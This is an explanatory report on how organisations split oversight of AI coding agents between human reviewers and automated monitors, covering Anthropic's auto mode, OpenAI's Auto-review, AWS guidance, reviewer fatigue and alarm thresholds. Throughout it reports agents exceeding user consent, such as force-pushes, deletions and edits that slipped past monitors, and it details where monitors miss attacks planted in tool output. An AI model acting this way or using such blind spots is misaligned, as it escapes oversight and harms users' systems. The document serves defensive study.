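| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

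The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also overturns some correct decisions, so the monitor misses more dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, and because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%.

An organisation could drop the second stage and have people check everything the first stage flags. In the running example, the first stage would flag about 93 actions a day, nine of them harmful, which just fits the budget of 100 reviews. With both stages, the monitor would flag about 12 actions, eight of them harmful. Dropping the second stage would therefore use nearly the whole budget to catch one more harmful action a day, and an organisation with 100,000 actions a day would need 9,300 daily reviews.

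Anthropic's account of the errors suggests that people's time would be better spent checking whether the user authorized an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to force-push. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried changing the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

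Under the current documentation, a user's message counts as consent only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is too vague to lift the block, and one approval normally covers one action. The monitor may not always follow this standard.

Since the monitor is better at detecting danger than consent, the best candidates for escalation are actions with a high residual loss that it would allow only because the user seems to have agreed. The user can usually confirm whether they agreed in seconds, without reading any code. The ranking formula gives these reviews a high value because they take so little time.

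### AWS and OpenAI draw the line elsewhere

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, advises its customers to rely more on people and fixed rules. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three tiers based on impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions need a person's approval first. In the running example, the 800 edits would run freely, the operator would be notified of the 180 actions outside the workspace, and reviewers would check all 20 privileged actions. They could use the remaining 80 reviews on actions in the middle tier, as in the full ranking, but those actions would already have taken effect.

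AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is much stricter. It suggests that only read-only operations should run without approval and that even low-risk changes need one reviewer. The edits and privileged actions in the example would then need 820 reviews a day, more than eight times the budget. The same page warns that sending every action to people leads them to approve without looking, and an organisation with many agents could easily cause this by following the page's baseline.

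AWS's advice on assigning tiers is more useful. The tier should depend on the kind of operation and its circumstances, such as the time of day, the source of the request, how often similar requests arrive and any recent unusual activity. AWS recommends using fixed rules to assign the tier. A language model may suggest one, but it shouldn't make the final decision if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could write text that causes it to label a dangerous request as low-risk. Anthropic addresses the same danger by keeping untrusted text away from its monitor.

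OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a sandbox to limit which files and networks it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, actions inside the sandbox run without a check, and a second agent decides whether to allow actions outside it. This second agent is a monitor, since no person is involved at this point. Unlike Anthropic's monitor, it receives the output of tools and can look up missing facts. This gives it more context, but also exposes it to anything an attacker has planted in what it reads. Codex stops after the monitor refuses 3 actions in a row, or 10 of the last 50 it checked in the same turn.

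In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713. In four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user. People therefore made three decisions instead of 720. In separate tests, the monitor approved 99.1% of requests that users had also approved, and it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. The 90.3% doesn't show that this monitor is better than Anthropic's auto mode, which scored 83%, because Anthropic used real cases.

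A sandbox's limits hold even when the monitor makes a mistake. A sandbox also lets an organisation reduce the number of checks without loosening the standard. If too many ordinary actions need approval, OpenAI recommends adjusting the boundary, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder, instead of teaching the monitor to approve more. But work inside the boundary can still cause harm. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that most of the harms in their tests happen inside the workspace, so Auto-review would never check them by default.

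### A test with unclear instructions

Auto mode also lets most edits in the workspace through unchecked. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that this can matter a great deal. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, created AmPermBench, a test with 128 requests, each asking an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. They varied how precisely the request named its target, how many items it could cover and whether it concerned a test or a production system.

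One request, for example, asks the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812", in an environment where very similar jobs belong to other people. An action counted as unsafe if it touched anything the request didn't cover. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe but allowed | Safe | Safe but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the monitor | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
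| Actions the monitor checked | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The file edits were a side effect of the agent working around missing tools. When it couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it removed entries from the file where the test environment listed them. Auto mode treated this as an ordinary edit in the project folder. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to avoid the monitor.

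The 81% miss rate is nearly five times Anthropic's 17%. The unchecked edits explain only a small part of the gap, since auto mode still missed 70.3% without them. Harder cases probably explain most of the rest. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which tests the judgement about consent that Anthropic had already identified as the monitor's weakness. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later, so they could not include overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest kind for a monitor to catch.

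The two tests also define failure differently. In AmPermBench, cancelling the wrong test job counts as much as cancelling the wrong production job. The monitor did somewhat better on production systems, where more was at stake, missing 74.7% of unsafe actions there and 88.1% on test systems. But if each production error counted ten times as much, the overall miss rate would still be 76%. The monitor's extra caution on production systems also led it to block 34.8% of safe actions there, compared with 9.2% on test systems.

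Ji and colleagues warn against using their figure to predict how auto mode performs in ordinary work, where instructions are usually less likely to be misunderstood. In April 2026, they tested one model in invented environments and used a language model to judge its actions (it agreed with a human on 44 of 50). Anthropic has since added a rule against commands on shared computing clusters that affect more than the job the user named. Most edits in the project folder still bypass the monitor. A follow-up test, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), takes its 69 tasks from documented incidents and other public records, which makes it harder to dismiss such misunderstandings as contrived.

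### Where fixed tiers fail

Auto mode wrongly assigned the edits in AmPermBench to a low tier based on the tool the agent used, but the loss depended on what the file controlled. Codex relies partly on tool descriptions to determine whether some outside tools need approval, so a careless description can let a dangerous tool run without approval. Rules that match particular words in a command can also fail, because an agent can often write the same command in another way.

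The usual solution is to treat an unknown action as belonging to the highest tier it might fit. Auto mode does this when an agent tries to delete everything in a location that the command doesn't spell out. It also refuses an action if the monitor returns no decision, and AWS recommends blocking by default when no reviewer answers in time. But uncertain actions can then take up review time that dangerous ones need, as overrated edits did in the running example. Auto mode avoids much of this problem because the agent can usually remove the uncertainty itself by writing out the full path and trying again.

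Another safeguard is to keep the rules that assign tiers where the agent can't change them. AWS recommends enforcing them at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Claude Code ignores auto mode settings stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own exceptions. This prevents an attacker or an agent from changing an action's tier, but it doesn't correct tiers that the organisation assigned wrongly.

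Correct labels don't help when the harm comes from many individually minor actions. Looking up one customer's record is trivial, but 10,000 lookups copy the database. Moving every lookup into a higher tier would use up the review budget, mostly on legitimate work. Auto mode can handle short sequences. It treats joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor evaluates the script's contents. For longer sequences, an organisation has to keep a running total of possible losses or have someone review the trajectory.

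Top tiers also tend to grow, because after an incident it is easier to add a kind of action than to argue for removing one. Anthropic described more than 20 default block rules when it presented auto mode, and its documentation now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action. It has also relaxed some rules, and now allows ordinary pushes to most branches of the repository the agent is working in. A longer list is little burden on Anthropic's users because a monitor applies it. When people have to check the top tier, every addition takes time from the actions already there. If the organisation in the example put all 200 actions other than edits into one urgent tier and reviewed 100 of them at random, it would prevent 29% of expected harm. If it called all 1,000 actions urgent, every action would again have an equal chance of review, and it would prevent 10%.

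One way to prevent this is to give the top tier a fixed number of reviews, so that anyone who adds a kind of action has to say which other kind will get fewer. AWS recommends checking regularly for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjusting the thresholds. It also allows standing approvals for routine operations, as long as each covers only a specific command or resource and people can revoke it. Without such limits, exceptions can leave a tier with almost nothing to review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had given standing approval to every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

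### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to be proportionate to their risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't set review tiers or a share of actions people must review, so companies will have to justify their own choices.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them only days before. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. High-risk systems already on the market by then will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.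 An agent that writes ordinary business software usually falls outside these categories, but one that screens job applicants would be covered.

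## How reviewers' attention limits the budget

Reviewers miss some harmful actions even when fresh, and they tend to miss more as the number of reviews rises. In the ranking calculations, however, reviewers were assumed to recognise harm every time, however many actions they had already checked. In practice, the reviews in a budget of 100 vary in quality, and enlarging the budget can leave an organisation worse protected.

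### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan built this effect into a small simulation. If ℓ is the number of reviews a person has done and *C* is that person's capacity, then

catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

The reviewer catches everything up to capacity. Each further review then lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, this happens at the 65th review.

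Turan applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions that a monitor had scored for risk. The safest escalation rate was neither the highest nor the lowest. Raising the cutoff lets through dangerous actions that the monitor doesn't escalate, but lowering it too far escalates so many actions that the reviewer becomes too tired to notice the dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
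|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The harm from extra reviews depends on their order, because in the model a review can only weaken the ones that come after it. If the reviewer could start with the most dangerous actions and work down, extra reviews at the end would do no harm. But actions arrive for approval in the order agents take them, so routine ones can use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one appears.

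The percentages are not targets for anyone else. Turan acknowledges that he assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it on people. He also labelled all the actions himself, and classed 83 of the 125 as dangerous. When two thirds of actions are dangerous, even review by a tired person is often worth having, which is why the safest rate was as high as 64%. With ordinary traffic, it would probably be far lower.

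Measuring a catch rate also requires agreement about what reviewers should catch. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but an organisation that hasn't told its reviewers which actions to stop can't measure how many they miss.

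### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic measured the catch rate on real people in a study it published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

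When shown a dangerous command, 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's block rate stayed flat.

Fatigue explains only part of this failure, because testers approved 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Limiting the number of prompts would have helped, but not nearly enough. Some of the decline may also reflect who reached the 50th prompt, since people who approve without reading get through more prompts.

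The monitor blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the monitor allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5% of what the monitor missed, so they added very little as a second check on the same prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. They would presumably have read more carefully if their own database had been at risk.

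Anthropic's usage data partly address that objection. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is limited evidence of inattention, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if 1% of actions were harmful. Stronger evidence is that 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. People who get too many prompts may stop reviewing altogether. Salerno and colleagues likewise warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals is weak evidence that a kind of action is safe.

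Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The comparison was not randomized, so users in the two groups may differ in their projects, skill and caution. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode would look safer even if it was not.

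Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted on his blog that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the monitor still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks through planted instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

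An independent experiment found a much higher catch rate under easier conditions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. The descriptions were in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so it isn't clear which of these explains the higher rate.

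Fewer prompts did not help in that experiment. Another 44 participants saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven that went too far, and they blocked 53.9%. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anybody. A shorter queue helps overloaded reviewers, but it doesn't make an unclear decision easier.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Reviewers can miss harm because it is rare, even when they aren't tired. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also decided more quickly that a picture had no tool when tools were rare.

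Experts show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, so that half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work. The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, but the radiologists did worse when they believed the patients were real, so weak motivation probably doesn't explain the result.

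Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that training doesn't remove the effect either. A particular kind of target can also be rare even when targets in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

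Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. The usual explanation is that people who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people during a search task whether they were thinking about something else, and attributed most of the effect to mind wandering. If they are right, breaks and shorter shifts should help reviewers catch rare harms as well as reduce fatigue.

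Judging a command is different from finding a shape in a picture, so these miss rates don't transfer directly. But the running example shows the problem for allocation. With a 1% base rate, the 100 ranked reviews contain on average one harmful action a day. A harmful privileged action appears about once every five days, or once in 500 reviews. Ranking by potential loss selects the actions that could do the most damage, but it doesn't make harmful actions any more common in the queue.

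A monitor that can separate harmful actions from harmless ones makes harmful actions more common among those a reviewer sees. In the earlier calculation, Anthropic's two-stage monitor would flag about 12 of the 1,000 actions, and eight of those would be harmful. A reviewer who receives those 12 has less to read and good reason to expect harmful actions among them.

### The running example with a tiring reviewer

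Suppose the organisation still selects actions by potential loss, and one person reviews them all in random order. The reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions up to the 40th review of the day. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 10%. These figures are invented, but the curve has the same slope as Turan's and starts lower.

| Arrangement | Average catch rate | Expected loss prevented | Share of the 96 units |
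|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 40 reviews | 80% | 19.2 | 20% |
| One reviewer, 60 reviews | 73% | 20.4 | 21% |
| One reviewer, 100 reviews | 50% | 18.0 | 19% |
| One reviewer, all 1,000 actions | 14% | 13.4 | 14% |
| One reviewer, 100 reviews, most dangerous first | 50% | 22.8 | 24% |
| Two reviewers, 50 reviews each | 78% | 28.0 | 29% |
| Three reviewers, about 33 reviews each | 80% | 28.8 | 30% |

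With perfect reviewers, 100 reviews prevented 36 units of harm. One reviewer who tires prevents half of that with the same number of reviews, and would prevent more by stopping after 40. The later reviews go to actions outside the workspace, where a harmful action does 20 units of harm, and they leave less attention for privileged actions, where it does 100. Each review after the 60th reduces the total harm prevented by an average of 0.06 units. The ranking formula omits this effect on other reviews because it calculates each review's value separately.

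The exact stopping point hardly matters here, since anything from 45 to 70 reviews comes within about 3% of the best result. Dividing the work matters much more. Two people sharing 100 reviews prevent over 50% more than one person doing them all, though adding a third person helps little. Capping reviews per person can therefore help more than raising the total number of reviews.

Reviewing the most dangerous actions first also helps, and it needs no extra staff. This is simple when people read records afterwards. If reviewers must approve actions in advance, the organisation would have to schedule privileged changes for the start of a shift, which suits planned maintenance better than an agent waiting mid-task.

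Uneven review is still better when reviewers tire. A tired reviewer who checks 100 actions at random prevents only 4.8 units, and ranked review prevents nearly four times as much.

### Test cases and caps

An organisation can't calculate its reviewers' catch rate from ordinary records, because nobody reports the harmful actions that reviewers approved. Airports measure theirs by inserting known threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects pictures of weapons or bombs onto X-ray images of real bags and gives screeners feedback on their performance. In some programmes, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

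The same method works for AI actions if the dangerous command exists only as text, as in Anthropic's study. Suppose five of the 100 daily reviews are test cases. They replace five reviews of actions outside the workspace, which would have prevented at most 1 unit of loss. After ten working days the organisation has 50 results. If reviewers stopped 40 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If the test cases are spread over the whole shift, the organisation can also see after some months where the rate begins to fall, and can set its cap from its own data instead of an assumed curve.

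Anthropic's figure of 50 prompts would be a poor substitute for that measurement because its testers answered prompts in the middle of other work, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each permission change may tire at a very different rate. A cap needs a rule for actions beyond the limit, which can wait for the next shift, go to another person or run with only the monitor's check. Without a cap, someone could deliberately wear reviewers down.

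Test cases may improve attention as well as measure it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was showing people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Airport screeners in the 2013 study did better during a set of bags with many threats, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the next set, where threats were rare again.

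Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the test cases through the work instead. In one of their experiments, students found 68.0% of rare targets without test cases and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not rise significantly. But in another experiment, where the test cases contained only one of two possible targets, students became no better at finding the other. So a reviewer whose test cases all involve deleted databases may get no better at noticing a leaked password.

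The improvement also takes up many reviews, because a quarter of the students' searches were test cases. If 25 of the 100 reviews in the running example were tests and the catch rate rose from 68% to 75.6%, the organisation would prevent 23.4 units instead of 24.5. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives another reason to limit test cases, stating in its subtitle that inserting catch trials does not improve sensitivity over double screening. A few test cases are well worth including for measurement, but using them to keep reviewers alert may not be worthwhile.

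### What to give people and what to leave to monitors

At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study, 100 ranked reviews would prevent about 5 of the 96 units. A monitor that checked all 1,000 actions and blocked 89% of the harmful ones would prevent about 85. For commands that look dangerous, routine human approval is a poor use of the budget.

That advantage doesn't extend to every kind of harm. At the 81% miss rate in Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode would prevent only about 18 units of harm. People should therefore review the questions of consent that the monitor handles badly.

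Reviewers also need to understand the decisions they are given. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files played a part in 31 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands.

Warning reviewers about the danger seems to help less. In that survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents clearly isn't enough to make people review carefully, though it probably doesn't cause them to review less carefully.

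Many of an AI agent's interruptions may be avoidable. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited customer-service agents to between one and three questions per task. This cut their estimate of the burden on users by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. The users were simulated and the questions were mostly about preferences, so the result is weak evidence about catching harm.

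People also seem to engage more when they review an agent's whole plan instead of individual actions. Anthropic's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. They probably rejected many of those plans because they didn't want them, not because the plans were dangerous, but rejecting a plan at least shows that the user considered it.

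## Reviewing single actions or whole trajectories

Approving a plan lets a person judge many actions in one decision. A person can also review a whole trajectory after the agent has finished, or the combined effect of all the agents working for one person or organisation. The unit of review affects which harms a reviewer can see, how long the review takes and whether there is still time to prevent harm.

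### What a reviewer can see

Many agents routinely read customer databases and send e-mails outside the company. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the two actions together may be a data leak, which nobody could detect by inspecting either one alone. A reviewer approving the e-mail sees an ordinary message unless the request also includes what the agent read beforehand.

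Harm can also come from the combined actions of several agents, which one agent's trajectory may not show. In an example from *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), one agent reads a contact's phone number from a sensitive source and a later agent writes it into calendar notes in another application. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm where an agent that has seen confidential deals hands a task to a trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule, but the exchange can breach the information barrier between the two sides of the firm. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove that some violations can be detected only by comparing two runs, so a monitor that looks at one run at a time can catch them only by also flagging harmless runs.

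| Unit | What the reviewer sees | Cost of a review | Can review still prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One step, plus any context in the request | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if the agent waits |
| Trajectory | Everything one agent did on a task | Roughly 10 to 35 minutes | Only what people can still undo, unless a monitor stops the run early |
| All agents of one principal | Totals and patterns across agents | Software keeps the totals and people decide on exceptions | Yes, if the software checks the total before each action |

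At a gate, a point where an action waits for approval, the reviewer can also see part of the trajectory. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the main work is deciding when to ask for approval and what context to present. If a request to send an e-mail lists the files the agent has opened, the reviewer learns about the earlier steps and can still stop the message.

Such a list can't repair damage the agent has already done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Faults usually entered early, often before the step that people labelled as decisive. Most trajectories already contained evidence that could have been used to stop the run. The systems detected a problem in only a third of the runs, and never undid it.

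### The cost of reading a trajectory

Most estimates of reading time come from researchers who needed labelled data. In *Counsel* (2026), people given a model's list of suspected errors took about 20 minutes to check a trajectory from a customer-service test and 30 minutes for one that involved code. *MAADBench* (2026) reports that each trajectory in an earlier dataset took one person 35 minutes, or about 115 minutes of total staff time including verification of the labels by four colleagues. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), who had a model's assessment of what had gone wrong and where, needed 8 to 12 minutes.

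The tasks differ too much to compare cleanly, but a model's notes probably save reviewers a good deal of time. However, reviewers might then check only what the notes mention. In *SearchAuditor*, annotators had to compare every passage the model proposed with the record, and could mark an earlier step as the critical one or discard the proposal.

Even a careful reading may not settle what went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step that caused each failure. When two of them read the same trajectory, they chose the same step in 40% of cases, and in 38% their answers were more than 20 steps apart. This disagreement matters a lot to an organisation that wants to know which kind of action should require human approval, though it may not matter to one that only wants to know whether harm occurred.

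At high volumes, only software can read everything. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories in five months. At half an hour each, people would need five million hours to review ten million trajectories. The monitor reviews each trajectory within 30 minutes of completion, rates its severity and alerts staff who can investigate. That is often soon enough to revoke a leaked password before someone uses it, but too late to prevent the leak. OpenAI hopes that faster reviews will eventually allow checks before actions take effect.

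### How false alarms add up

An organisation that has a monitor check every action may still want to count false alarms per trajectory, because one alarm is enough to stop the agent or call in a person. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags a harmless action with probability *p*. It leaves that action alone with probability 1 − *p*, and leaves *n* harmless actions alone with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ if its errors are independent. So

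chance of flagging a harmless trajectory = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| False alarm rate per action | 1 action | 10 actions | 20 actions | 50 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% | 8% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |

A monitor that wrongly flags one in 20 harmless actions would interrupt 40% of harmless tasks with ten actions. Even at the 0.4% error rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, it would interrupt 18% of harmless tasks with 50 actions.

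Errors are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds that hold however the errors are related. The chance of flagging a harmless trajectory is at least *p* and at most *np* (or 1, if *np* is more than 1). It equals *p* if the monitor always flags either every action in a trajectory or none, and *np* if no trajectory gets more than one false alarm. For ten actions, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance is between 5% and 50%. Real monitors probably fall below the figure for independent errors, because a legitimate task that looks suspicious at one step, such as a security audit, tends to look suspicious at the next.

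If errors are independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of harmless 100-step trajectories requires a rate per action of 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.051%. That is one false alarm in about 1,950 actions, nearly eight times stricter than auto mode's rate. A rate of 0.05%, only slightly stricter, is enough whether or not errors are independent.

Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch real harm. If it detects 30% of harmful actions, it will flag 83% of trajectories that contain five such actions, again assuming detections are independent. This helps against a hijacked agent that takes several harmful actions in a row, but not against a single mistaken deletion.

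### Why a good ranking can produce a useless alarm

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Gao tested a monitor that used a small language model's internal activity to predict whether the model, acting as an agent, would carry out instructions planted in a tool result it had just received. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92. Because real systems may retry a task, Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any of the harmless attempts set off the monitor. He used separate cases to set the cutoff so that this should happen in at most 5% of cases.

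At that cutoff, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once. With a 10% budget, it caught four. Two other versions of the monitor caught more than half at the 10% setting, but they raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases, about twice what the budget allowed.

This failure does not show in the AUROC because the AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless attempts, while the cutoff depends only on the few harmless attempts with the highest scores. If those score above nearly all the harmful attempts, a cutoff high enough to avoid false alarms also misses those harmful attempts. Counting ten attempts as one case makes this worse, because each case has ten chances to produce an unusually high score.

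Gao doesn't conclude that such monitors always fail. In two of his other tests, which involved no repeated attempts, monitors caught 64% and 72% of the target cases at a 5% budget. The test with 38 cases also had two fewer than he had required in advance. That test is strong evidence against choosing a monitor by its AUROC, but only weak evidence of how often monitors fail in practice.

An organisation also needs enough harmless cases to set the cutoff. Suppose it uses the highest score among *m* of them. That cutoff will produce false alarms in more than 5% of future harmless cases only if all *m* came from the lowest-scoring 95%, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. That probability first drops below 5% at *m* = 59, so the organisation needs at least 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms within a 5% limit. A 10% limit needs 29. In a fourth test, Gao had only 23 independent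 harmless cases, too few for either limit, so his procedure raised no alarms.

The 59 cases have to be independent, so 59 actions from one trajectory are not enough. In the running example, if the agents' 1,000 daily actions form 20 trajectories, the organisation would collect enough cases in about three days. Someone would also have to confirm that each trajectory was harmless, which would take about 30 hours at half an hour each. With just 59 cases, the cutoff has to be the highest score among them, where the expected false alarm rate is only 1.7%. More cases would let the organisation lower the cutoff and catch more harm within the same budget.

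Alarm scores may not help people decide which alarms to review first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) finds that true and false alarms about trajectories often have similar scores and remain mixed when sorted by score.

### Warning before the run ends

A monitor that follows a trajectory as it grows can use some of the context of a full reading while there is still a chance to intervene. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained one on about 44,000 recorded runs from four tests of agents that browse the web, help customers, or work with code and other software. The training data showed only whether each run had succeeded. After each step, the monitor estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps.

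Huang and colleagues avoided the compounding problem by setting the cutoff on whole runs, so that each run counts as at most one false alarm, however many steps it has. They took the highest score that each successful run in a separate set reached at any step, and placed the cutoff so that about 10% of those maximum scores lay above it. On the customer-service test, 70 of 718 successful runs had a maximum above the cutoff.

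With this 10% budget, the monitor caught 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the test, when averaged over different warning periods. On average, its first alarm came with 15% to 39% of a failing run left, counting missed runs as zero. On three of the tests, some older methods caught at least as many failures, but their alarms came just before the end, too late to prevent much.

Choosing a warning period involves a tradeoff between warning early and catching more failures. On the customer-service test, a monitor trained to predict failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failing runs, with 17% of the run left on average. A monitor trained to predict failure at any later point caught 88%, with 55% left. An organisation worried about irreversible actions may prefer the second monitor because it warns earlier, even though it misses more failures.

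The false alarm rate on that test was between 11% and 13% for every warning period, somewhat over budget. The training data also included other runs of the tasks in the test, so performance on new tasks could be worse. The alarms were for failures to complete a task, which occurred in 34% to 78% of runs. Harmful trajectories are much rarer, so most alarms about them would be false even at the same error rates.

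Stopping too early also has drawbacks. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,139 model-generated trajectories in which danger develops gradually. It marks the first sign of risk in each one and the point where continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor should step in between these two points. For example, an agent learns that some files carry a "critical asset" tag, and later tries to delete them all without confirmation.

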